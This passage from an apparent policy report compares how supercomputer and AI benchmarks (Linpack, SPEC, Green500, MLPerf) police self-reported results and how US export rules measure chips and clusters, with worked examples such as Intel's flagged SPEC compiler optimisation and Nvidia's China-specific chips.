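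Kramer mainly argued that the ranking leads centres to buy worse computers. For the same money, he wrote, Blue Waters could have had three to four times its peak performance if the centre had bought only nodes with graphics chips and very little memory and storage. That machine would almost certainly have topped the list, but many research teams would have struggled to use it. He also complained that some centres listed systems months before scientists could work on them, and that a site's rank depended heavily on how much it had spent. He wanted submitters to publish the cost, memory and storage of each machine alongside its score.

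Kramer had an interest in saying this, since he was in effect conceding that Blue Waters as built might not rank first. But a buyer with a fixed budget does face the trade-off he described.

The centre timed real work instead of Linpack. *Blue Waters one year later* (Dunning and Kramer, 2012) describes the Sustained Petascale Performance test, a set of 12 complete applications from the research teams that were going to use the machine. The test timed each application from start to finish, including reading and writing data. Each application used between a fifth and a half of the system, and several also ran on all of it. Four of the 12 had already exceeded one petaflop/s. The National Science Foundation set three further tests, which ran for 16 to more than 60 hours on almost the whole machine. The measured time included saving progress and restarting after failures.

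### The case for keeping Linpack

Jack Dongarra, who collects the Linpack scores, shares many of these concerns. When he and Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories proposed the HPCG benchmark in 2013, they argued that Linpack had become less and less representative of real applications, which depend more on moving data. They worried that designers who pursued a high Linpack score would make choices that were wrong for their machines' actual work. They designed HPCG to reward the memory and network improvements that real applications need. They didn't propose to abolish Linpack, and the TOP500 organisers now publish results for both benchmarks.

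Linpack's defenders reply that a simple test that hardly changes is valuable in itself. The machine that led the first TOP500 list in 1993 scored about 60 billion FLOP/s, so LineShine is around 37 million times as fast at the same task. The Blue Waters test doesn't allow such comparisons, because a centre with different users would choose different applications and have to replace them as research changed. In *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (Shah, 2024), the computer scientist Kathy Yelick calls the TOP500 "an amazing historical record", but says that nobody should use it to design machines or decide which ones to buy. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory says his engineers also used Linpack to find weak components in Aurora, a new machine with an untried chip design.

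Yelick's distinction seems right, and it matters to buyers. In June 2026, SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia B200 chips, ranked 21st on Linpack but eighth on HPCG and seventh on HPL-MxP, where it ran 24.4 times as fast as on Linpack. Anyone who chose a computer by its Linpack rank would underrate CHIE-4 for both sparse simulations and AI.

Kramer objected that Linpack tests only dense systems, when scientists use many other methods. That objection applies less to AI training, which does most of its arithmetic on dense matrices. HPCG is therefore even less like training than Linpack is, while HPL-MxP is closer because it lowers the precision and keeps the dense matrices. When a chip runs a finished model for a single user, however, it may have to read all the model's numbers from memory to produce each word, and use each number only once. Memory then limits its speed, much as it does in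 HPCG.

### Where the AI clusters are

Lockwood writes that AI and cloud companies "really never started submitting" their systems. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running Linpack a distraction for owners of private clusters. The direct cost is modest. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and could rent out each one for $2 an hour, a run as long as LineShine's would cost it $900,000 in lost rental income, plus whatever its engineers spent on practice runs. A company that has spent billions on chips could easily afford that, and it would be worth paying if a high rank brought in enough customers.

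The score might also be unflattering, because AI chips devote most of their arithmetic units to low precision and the ban on the Ozaki scheme prevents their owners from using those units to improve it. Entrants must also disclose their hardware and location, which AI developers often prefer to keep secret.

The top of the Linpack list leaves out most of the largest AI machines. According to Reuters, the 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that xAI's Colossus cluster was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. 翁 reports an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Measured by 16-bit speed, LineShine has less than 0.1% of the capacity of the AI chips installed worldwide.

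The list includes some commercial systems, such as Eagle and CHIE-4. Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* also mentions entries from Nvidia, the cloud company Nebius and the translation company DeepL. But because the list is voluntary, nobody can use it to estimate a company's or a country's total compute.

Some of China's public machines are also missing from the list. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, reports two unlisted systems with peaks of about 1.5 and 2.05 exaflop/s and suspects there are several more. The team that trained its atomic models on LineShine also used a second Chinese exascale system with 45,056 accelerators. No machine matching that description is in the top ten, although the system may well be better suited to AI than LineShine.

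### What a test of AI training would need

A test that represents AI training would have to use the same precisions as developers, and its rules would have to specify those precisions so that scores are comparable. It would also have to multiply matrices of the sizes found in real models and include the steps between multiplications, when chips often wait for memory. The chips would have to exchange results throughout the test, as they do when they train one model together.

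The test should also last long enough for failures to affect the score. JUPITER passed one exaflop/s in a Linpack run of two hours and seven minutes that apparently used all 5,884 of its nodes. Lockwood doubts that any production job will repeat this, because a machine of that size rarely has every node working. A training run can last for months, so it has to survive many failures.

Finally, a test should measure how long the machine takes to produce a useful result, because a higher rate of arithmetic doesn't always mean an earlier finish. For example, the fastest version of the tsunami-warning program that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing reached 5.2% of peak performance on El Capitan's hardware, while a slower version reached 5.5%.

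HPL-MxP meets only part of this standard. It uses dense matrices and low precision, and it correctly shows that El Capitan has far more low-precision speed than LineShine. But its rules never fixed the precision. Japan's AIST institute ran the test on its ABCI 3.0 system at both 16 and 8 bits, and the system took both sixth and tenth place in one edition. The June 2026 table lists both scores, 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s, so the choice of precision alone nearly doubled the result. The test also uses a single enormous matrix, which hardware can process more efficiently than the smaller ones in many models, and it involves no training.

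HPL-MxP is a reasonable test of how fast a large machine can do low-precision arithmetic, but it doesn't predict well how long the machine would take to train a model. Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's organisers, acknowledged in 2024 that the field needed better benchmarks for AI systems. MLPerf is a better predictor because it measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality.

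## How SPEC, the Green500 and MLPerf police their results

MLPerf resembles AI work more closely than Linpack does, but vendors run the tests and submit their own scores. Entrants to the Green500 efficiency ranking and to SPEC, whose tests vendors use to advertise processors, do the same. A regulator that asks developers for compute figures will likewise depend on the companies it regulates, so it matters which of these bodies' rules have worked.

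### SPEC and the Intel compiler

SPEC (the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation) distributes its processor tests as the source code of real programs. The tester uses a compiler to translate each program into processor instructions, runs it, and compares its running time with a reference machine's. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results.

In February 2024, SPEC attached a note to more than 2,000 published results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave the first count, and Tom's Hardware later put it at more than 2,600. An Intel compiler had sped up one test, a program that converts XML documents into other formats, by "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", as SPEC (2023) wrote on one affected result. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation. It kept the old scores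 in its database "for historical reference" and did not call them non-compliant.

TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* cites an estimate by Michael Larabel of the website Phoronix that the optimisation could have inflated scores by about 9% on SPEC's speed measure and 4% on its throughput measure. The overall score is a geometric mean of ten tests, so even these small increases require a large speedup if only one test improves. That test would have to run 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 times as fast to raise the score by 4%, and about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by 9%.

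SPEC doesn't explain in its note how anyone found the problem, but outsiders could confirm it because SPEC publishes the time for every test as well as the total. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an HPE server that used the old compiler with a Dell server that had a slightly faster Intel chip and a newer compiler. The Dell won nine of the ten tests but fell well behind on the XML test. Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC published its notes, so ServeTheHome suspected that someone had discovered it much earlier. Most of the affected results were for a generation of chips that Intel had already replaced, so the correction came too late for many buyers.

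The rule SPEC applied was fairly vague. Under rule 1.4 of the 2017 tests, anyone who publishes a score claims that the methods behind it improve performance "for a class of programs larger than" the tests themselves. In the same rule, SPEC (2020) conceded that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation from one aimed only at the benchmark.

The rules for the 2026 tests are more exact. SPEC now bans "benchmark specials", which it defines as methods that recognise the benchmark by name, contain parts of its code, or depend on information that could only have come from it. A method is acceptable if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method switched on and off. When a method meets both conditions or neither, the committee has to weigh less definite evidence, such as whether the method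 would ever take effect in ordinary software.

The 1.75% threshold is low. A vendor could make a benchmark run 50% faster and meet the threshold with a 2% gain on just one other program, as long as that program was widely used. But the Intel optimisation seems to fit the description of a method that depends on prior knowledge of the benchmark, so finding such a program would only have sent the case to the committee. Under the new rule, SPEC must also be able to review the source code of any program that vendors offer as evidence.

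SPEC relies on its members to enforce its rules. It employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. Testers may skip committee review and publish compliant results elsewhere, but any SPEC member can then demand the raw files. The tester must make them available to interested members within ten working days, and they then count as public information. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a high score, and a rival learns from the files that it took 50 chips. The rival may then advertise a nearly equal score from 25.

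SPEC also bans the copying that probably occurred on the TOP500. The tester must measure the actual system named in the result, and each result covers only one system. SPEC allows estimates for performance, but each estimated number must have "estimated" or "est." next to it, not in a footnote.

The companies named on the flagged results may have done nothing wrong. In the flagged result from the Chinese server maker xFusion, the optimisation was in a compiler that xFusion had obtained from Intel. An AI developer could similarly report the wrong training compute because a supplier's software was faulty, and a rule that punished only deliberate misreporting would leave that figure uncorrected.

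### Choosing when to measure power

For the Green500, owners divide their machine's Linpack speed by the electrical power it draws. Power is harder to measure than speed because metering a whole supercomputer takes expensive equipment, and the reading may include storage or other machines in the building. The organisers therefore let owners measure part of the machine and estimate the total from that. EE HPC WG, a working group on energy-efficient supercomputing, writes the measurement rules with the organisers and defines three levels of measurement quality. An entry must meet all of a level's requirements to claim it.

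Level 1, the easiest, used to let an owner measure only one sixty-fourth of the servers, for a fifth of the run, and leave out the network. The owner could choose any fifth within the middle 80% of the run. The assumption was that a machine draws about the same power throughout Linpack.

In 2015, Scogland, Azose and colleagues showed in *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* that this was no longer true of machines with graphics chips. The matrix shrinks as Linpack runs, so towards the end there is too little work to keep fast chips busy, and their power draw falls. The table gives the paper's figures for four machines. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much more efficient each machine would appear if its owner reported the power draw in the final fifth of the run as the average for the whole run.

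| Machine | Power over the whole run, kW | Power in the last fifth, kW | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse (ordinary processors) | 398.7 | 398.2 | 0.1% |
| Sequoia (ordinary processors) | 11,503.3 | 11,244.2 | 2.3% |
| Piz Daint (with graphics chips) | 833.4 | 698.4 | 19% |
| L-CSC (with graphics chips) | 59.1 | 46.8 | 26% |

The old rule excluded the last tenth of the run, so owners could get close to this much but not quite reach it. The owners of L-CSC, which ranked first in November 2014, could have claimed 23.9% better efficiency by moving the measurement window, which is more than the machine's real lead of under 20% over the third-placed machine. In 2013, TSUBAME-KFC's team cut that machine's measured power by 10.9% by picking what it called an "optimal" interval. An owner could also program the processors to slow down during the measured interval and speed up afterwards.

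None of this broke the rules, and TSUBAME-KFC's figure correctly measured the power drawn during the interval. The same problem could arise with training compute. If a developer with the 4,000-chip cluster described earlier used the 30% utilisation from a slow week instead of the 40% average, it would report that its run was below the EU's threshold when it was actually above.

### Choosing which servers to measure

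Servers with identical parts also differ in power draw, because no two chips come out of the factory quite the same. Scogland and colleagues measured individual servers in six large systems and found a standard deviation of about 1.5% to 3% of the average. They used this to work out how many servers an owner should sample:

n = (1.96 ÷ λ × σ/μ)²

Here λ is the acceptable error, σ/μ is the standard deviation as a share of the average, and 1.96 is the usual factor for 95% confidence. With a deviation of 2% and an acceptable error of 1%, n is 15.4, so 16 servers are enough. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the machine. Measuring one sixty-fourth of an 18,688-server machine means measuring 292 servers, far more than necessary, while on a 210-server machine it means measuring only four, and the error could reach 3.2%.

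The formula assumes a random sample. Manufacturers give each chip its own voltage setting, which software can read, so an owner could measure only the servers whose chips need the lowest voltage. Fans make an even bigger difference, over 100 watts per server on L-CSC. Scogland and colleagues suggested fixing the fan speed and choosing chips with mid-range voltages, but thought these ideas were still too imprecise to become rules.

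Researchers recommended measuring power over the entire main phase of the run, on at least 16 servers or a tenth of the machine, whichever is more. The Green500's organisers adopted a version of this in January 2016, according to *Trends in Energy-Efficient Supercomputing* (Feng, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2020).

| | Old Level 1 | New Level 1 | New Level 2 | New Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time measured | A fifth of the middle 80%, or one minute if longer | Whole main phase | Main phase and full run | Main phase and full run, with energy metered continuously |
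| Minimum share of servers | 1/64 or 2 kW | 1/10, 15 servers or 2 kW | 1/8, 15 servers or 10 kW | All |
| Network | Left out | Measured or estimated | Measured or estimated | Measured |

Where a cell lists several minimums, the largest applies. The new rules also limit the meter's error, from 5% at Level 1 to 1% at Level 3. EE HPC WG's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* requires an owner who doesn't measure the network to use an upper bound based on the maximum power in the manufacturers' specifications. The upper bound is clever because an owner who skips the measurement gets a worse score.

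That document, a release candidate, also accepted any Level 1 sample that drew at least 40 kW, an option missing from the organisers' 2020 summary. LineShine draws 42,220 kW, so 40 kW is the power draw of about 21 of its 22,680 servers. By the formula above, 21 servers chosen at random would be more than enough, but an owner free to choose could pick the best 21 in the whole machine.

Stricter measurement lowers scores. The German supercomputer SuperMUC scored 1,055 million FLOP/s per watt at Level 1, but 994 million when its operators measured more than an eighth of the machine and included the network (EE HPC WG, 2014).

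### Missing power figures

The new rules improved the measurements that owners submit, but owners don't have to submit any. In November 2014, 233 of the 267 power figures on the Green500 were estimated rather than measured. By June 2020, measured figures were much more common, but roughly 300 of the 500 systems had no power figure. Of the systems new to the list that year, 12 had a power figure and 41 did not. One Fujitsu site asked the organisers to make power reporting mandatory.

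Feng (2021) counted 42 entries at Level 2 or 3 in June 2021, up from 23 three years earlier. The Swiss national centre found Level 3 no harder than the lower levels and wanted it to be the only level, but the Fujitsu site thought it too demanding for its equipment. Microsoft's Eagle still had no published power figure in June 2026.

Readers also can't recalculate many of the scores from the published figures. In June 2026, TOP500 listed the German system Capella with a speed of 24.06 petaflop/s and a power draw of 445 kW, which makes 54.1 billion FLOP/s per watt. Its listed efficiency is 68.1 billion, about a quarter higher. The top-ranked system, KAIROS, has a similar gap of 11%. The likely reason is that the table combines the speed and power of one run with the efficiency of another, which owners may do with the machine tuned for low power. A reader who doesn't know this would think the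 figures were wrong. The organisers require the second run to use the same full machine and problem size, so an owner can't rank a large system by speed and a small part of it by efficiency.

### MLPerf's fixed quality targets

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf and sets the quality a model has to reach in each training benchmark. In a long-running image benchmark, for example, the model had to label 75.9% of the test images correctly. Without a fixed target, a vendor could use very low-precision arithmetic and report a fast time for a model that had learned less.

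In MLPerf's closed division, entrants train the same model by essentially the same method as a reference program, so differences in time come mostly from the hardware and its software. In the open division, they may change the model or the method as long as they reach the target. Training time varies partly by chance because training starts from random numbers, so entrants repeat each test several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the others. The organisers also compare the amount of training data each entry needed with the amount the reference program needed, since an entry that needed suspiciously little has probably departed from the prescribed method.

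MLPerf entrants must submit their code and run logs. The other entrants examine these files and can raise objections before MLCommons publishes them with the scores. A competitor who knows how to speed up the same model on similar chips is well placed to recognise a forbidden shortcut. MLPerf's rules for testing trained models have also provided for audits of up to two systems per round, one of them chosen at random.

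Critics of MLPerf complain that vendors enter only the tests that suit their chips and then spend months tuning for them. The organisers have replied that many systems are built for only a few kinds of model, and that no single weighting of the tests would suit every buyer, so they publish no overall score. To reduce the advantage of large companies, they let entrants adopt one another's training settings during the review and rerun the test.

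That is a good argument against an overall score, but it doesn't address selective entry. A blank in the results may mean the chip was slow or the company had too few engineers, and buyers can't tell which. SPEC avoids this problem within each suite by requiring results from all the tests for a score.

### Which checks depend on rivals

| | SPEC | Green500 | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | Configuration, compiler settings, time for each test | Speed and efficiency, often power | Scores, code and logs |
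| Reviewers | Committee of members, if the tester publishes through SPEC | The list's organisers | Other entrants, and an auditor for a few systems |
| Action against a bad result | Demand a new test, refuse publication or add a note | Remove the entry | Reject it during review |
| Hard to catch | Tuning that also helps a few real programs | A favourable choice of servers | Tests the vendor chose not to enter |

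A regulator could copy the Green500's measurement rules without publishing anything. It could require developers to count operations over all of training instead of scaling up from a sample, and to use an upper bound for any part they didn't measure. For the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier, an upper bound based on the chips' 16-bit peak would be 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with an actual 3.1 × 10²⁵. A developer near a threshold would have good reason to keep proper records, because the upper bound could put it over.

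SPEC's separation of estimates from measurements and its deadline for producing raw files would also work in a confidential report. Random audits don't depend on publication either, and may work better in private, because a developer can show more to an official bound by secrecy than it would to a competitor.

The power to remove a result would have to change if a public authority held it. The TOP500's terms rule out court review when its operator removes an entry, but a public authority generally has to give reasons and face appeals. It therefore needs definitions at least as exact as SPEC's new ones.

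Other checks work only if outsiders can see or repeat the results. SPEC expects that anyone can buy the components of a tested machine and repeat the result, but repeating a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. ServeTheHome could show the size of the compiler's effect from two public web pages, which no outsider could do with a confidential filing.

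Review by competitors is the hardest part to replace. Rivals have the expertise to find a trick, but they have a commercial reason to look for it only if it puts them at a disadvantage. The server makers that used Intel's compiler all benefited from the higher scores, so they had little reason to complain. AI developers might likewise all prefer a narrow definition of training compute, so none would object to a rival's low figure. A regulator therefore needs its own technical staff or auditors, and some records that don't come from the developer, such as a cloud provider's.

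## US limits on chips and computing clusters

US export officials calculate a chip's speed from its specification, rather than running a benchmark that companies could tune for, and require a licence above a set figure. But chip designers can do the same calculation and keep a chip just below the limit. Nvidia designed such chips for China, which is partly why the US government has rewritten its formula several times since 2022.

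### Older limits on computers

In the 1990s, US officials measured computers by composite theoretical performance. They added up the peak speeds of a machine's processors and gave less weight to arithmetic on shorter numbers. An operation on b-bit numbers had a weight of ⅓ + b/96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation counted as half.

Ordinary chips soon exceeded the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as fast enough to count as a supercomputer under export law. Officials kept raising the limit for countries such as China and Russia, from as little as 2 billion operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002. A buyer could also get around a limit on single machines by networking several slower ones, as many research groups were already doing.

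In 2006 the government switched to adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic. The peak is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. This metric is reasonable for physical simulations but captures little of the performance of AI chips. Nvidia's H20, for example, performs 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits but only about 1 trillion at 64 bits, so its adjusted peak is about 0.9 trillion, compared with about 60 trillion for the H100.

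### The October 2022 rule and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought low-precision arithmetic into the calculation. The Bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions at once:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more
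- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

A chip could reach the 4,800 threshold with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Exporters had to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and the dense figure if the manufacturer also gave a sparse one. The second condition, on data transfer between chips, made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

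Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. A manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by changing only one of the two, so Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with the H100 and named the new version the H800. Both modified chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals.

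Nvidia complied with the law by selling chips below the government's limit. The Bureau's rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to reach 600 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia said when it announced the A800 that the chip could not be reprogrammed to do so.

The slower links were inconvenient, but developers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication, and the model was still among the best openly available when it came out in December 2024.

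### Total processing performance and performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau concluded that chips outside it could train AI models nearly as well as those inside. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the link-speed condition and added one based on the chip's area. It also tidied up the first formula, because commenters had pointed out that there were several ways to do the calculation. The two measures are:

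total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon, in square millimetres

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. If the result varies with precision, the highest value counts. The die area used to calculate performance density includes only silicon made with non-planar transistors.

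| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | TPP | Area, mm² | Performance density | Links, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The Bureau put data-centre chips into two classes. The stricter class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. It includes the A800 and H800. The second class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. For this second class, exporters could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for an objection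 instead of applying for a licence.

The density measure makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by splitting one restricted chip into several smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would need licences. Cutting it into ten would avoid the requirement because each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, below the 1,600 minimum at which the density measure applies. But a buyer would need ten chips and a lot of extra networking to replace one H100.

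The Bureau exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't "designed or marketed" for data centres, so that most gaming cards wouldn't need licences. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was slightly over the limit, at about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced a Chinese version with 11% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,707. Its performance density is about 7.7, which would put it in the strictest class if Nvidia sold it for data centres, so its legal treatment depends partly on what Nvidia says it is for.

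### How the H20 fitted the new limits

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, so it falls outside both classes. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled, and the large area keeps its density under the limit. On a 500 mm² chip, the same TPP would give a density of 4.7 and put it in the second class. The density limit makes compliance expensive because the manufacturer must use a lot of silicon for a modest amount of arithmetic.

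The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Bureau had removed the link-speed condition when it introduced performance density, so Nvidia could use fast links again and gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training, but its fast memory helps when running a finished model for a single user. An H20 can read a model that fills 70 gigabytes of memory in full about 57 times per second, compared with 48 times for an H100, so it could produce words about 19% faster.

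Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and it still enabled AI work, she would restrict its export the next day. The government took longer to restrict the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of them. Nvidia reported that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

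Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that the export controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese customers to buy from Huawei and other local suppliers. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales.

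The government had a reasonable case for treating memory as important, but it made the change in a private letter about one chip. Another manufacturer could not have known from the published formula that a chip with the H20's combination of features would need a licence.

### A limit on memory bandwidth

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January, still requires exporters to get a licence, but the Bureau now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

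The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to the infrastructure company Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Its TPP is within 1% of the limit, and officials seem to have fitted the limit to the chip, which AMD had launched more than a year earlier. If the limit had come first, so small a gap would suggest that the designer had aimed for it.

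The Bureau's definition of memory bandwidth includes all memory, wherever it is, unless the manufacturer has already counted its connection in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". There is no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could in principle lower the memory figure by connecting some of the memory through the interconnect. Applicants must disclose both figures and explain any change to the chip's specification since its launch, which should make this workaround easy to notice.

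Two other conditions make it hard to design a new chip just for China. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule qualify. For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau also can't exceed 50% of the total TPP that the manufacturer has shipped to American customers. A chip like the A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, would have few or no American sales and therefore almost no export allowance.

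The Bureau also no longer relies on the manufacturer's published specifications. An independent American laboratory must test a sample that it chooses from every shipment. This avoids the problem described earlier with Green500 power measurements, where owners could pick their most efficient servers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a critical forum post, attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying and describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. The ratio is 6.7 by TPP but only 1.2 by memory bandwidth, so the size of the concession depends on whether the buyer wants to train models or run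 them.

### CPUs with an accelerator's arithmetic

Jimmy Goodrich, an expert Reuters interviewed about LineShine, argues that the system's many-core processors expose a gap in rules written around accelerators. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs). According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, the LX2 CPU has 304 cores, each with its own matrix unit for 8-bit to 64-bit formats. The LX2's 16-bit speed of 240 trillion FLOP/s gives it a TPP of roughly 3,840, or about 60% more than the H20's.

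The formula would cover such a chip. A TPP of 3,840 is in the range for the second class, and the density would be high enough unless the silicon covered more than 2,400 mm², about three times the area of an H100. The gap is more in how the Bureau described the chips. In 2022 it listed examples under the main control, including graphics processors, "neural processors" and vision processors, but not CPUs, which it put first on a similar list for a much weaker control. The main list isn't exhaustive, so leaving CPUs out doesn't exempt them. But a company that sells server CPUs could easily assume the rule is about other chips and never calculate the TPP of its CPUs.

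A clearer list would not have stopped LineShine, because an export licence has no effect on a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes at home. Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese manufacturer SMIC the obvious candidate to have made the chip, although nobody has confirmed it. The US has more influence when a designer uses a factory abroad. That factory must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without US approval belongs in the strictest class, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Calling the chip a CPU doesn't remove that presumption.

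### Executive Order 14110 and the 10²⁰ cluster

Chip limits apply to each chip, however many a buyer already has. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, also dealt with what owners built from them. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. As Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, explains, the cluster had to be in a single data centre, with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. (Developers also had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.)

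The order didn't specify the precision of those operations or whether sparsity counted, and both greatly affected how many H100s an owner could have without reporting.

| Operations counted | Trillion per second per H100 | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 101,113 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,531 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 25,266 |

The choice of precision determined whether xAI's Colossus cluster exceeded the threshold when it opened in 2024. Its roughly 100,000 H100s could perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, about 1% below the threshold, and nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits. The 8-bit reading was probably the better one, because the order covered integer as well as floating-point operations and referred to the "theoretical maximum". But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued for the 16-bit reading.

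In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and on the largest training runs, including those planned for the next six months. The proposal excluded sparsity, which rules out the last row of the table, but it didn't specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

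### What multiplying by bit length corrects

If the order had used TPP, the two remaining rows would have shown the same result. A capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits is 1.6 billion TPP, and an owner needs about 101,000 H100s to reach it, whether TPP is calculated from the 16-bit or the 8-bit speed. The choice of precision matters more for newer chips that also support 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. Without a fixed precision, a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could mean about 44,000 of these chips or 11,000, while a threshold of 1.6 billion TPP means about 44,000 at either precision.

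The multiplication counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers, but a model trained at lower precision still needs about the same number of operations. A chip just under a TPP of 4,800 can do about 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. When the Bureau chose 4,800 in 2022, most developers trained at 16 bits. As they move to 8 and 4 bits, chips under the same limit can do more useful work.

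TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. The January 2026 policy addresses this for exports to China with a separate memory limit. A cluster threshold based on TPP alone would treat 50,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s as equivalent.

### Where one cluster ends

Any cluster threshold also needs a rule for which machines belong together. Suppose an owner has two halls of 60,000 H100s each, and all the servers have links of 400 gigabits per second. Each hall has a dense 16-bit peak of 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the owner must report only if the halls count as one cluster. The executive order counted machines as one cluster only if they were at a single site and had links of over 100 gigabits per second. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition but raised the required link speed to more than 300 gigabits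 per second.

| Location of the two halls | Link between them, gigabits per second | Executive order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | 400 | Report | Report |
| Same data centre | 200 | Report | No report |
| Different data centres | 400 | No report | Report |
| Different data centres | 50 | No report | No report |

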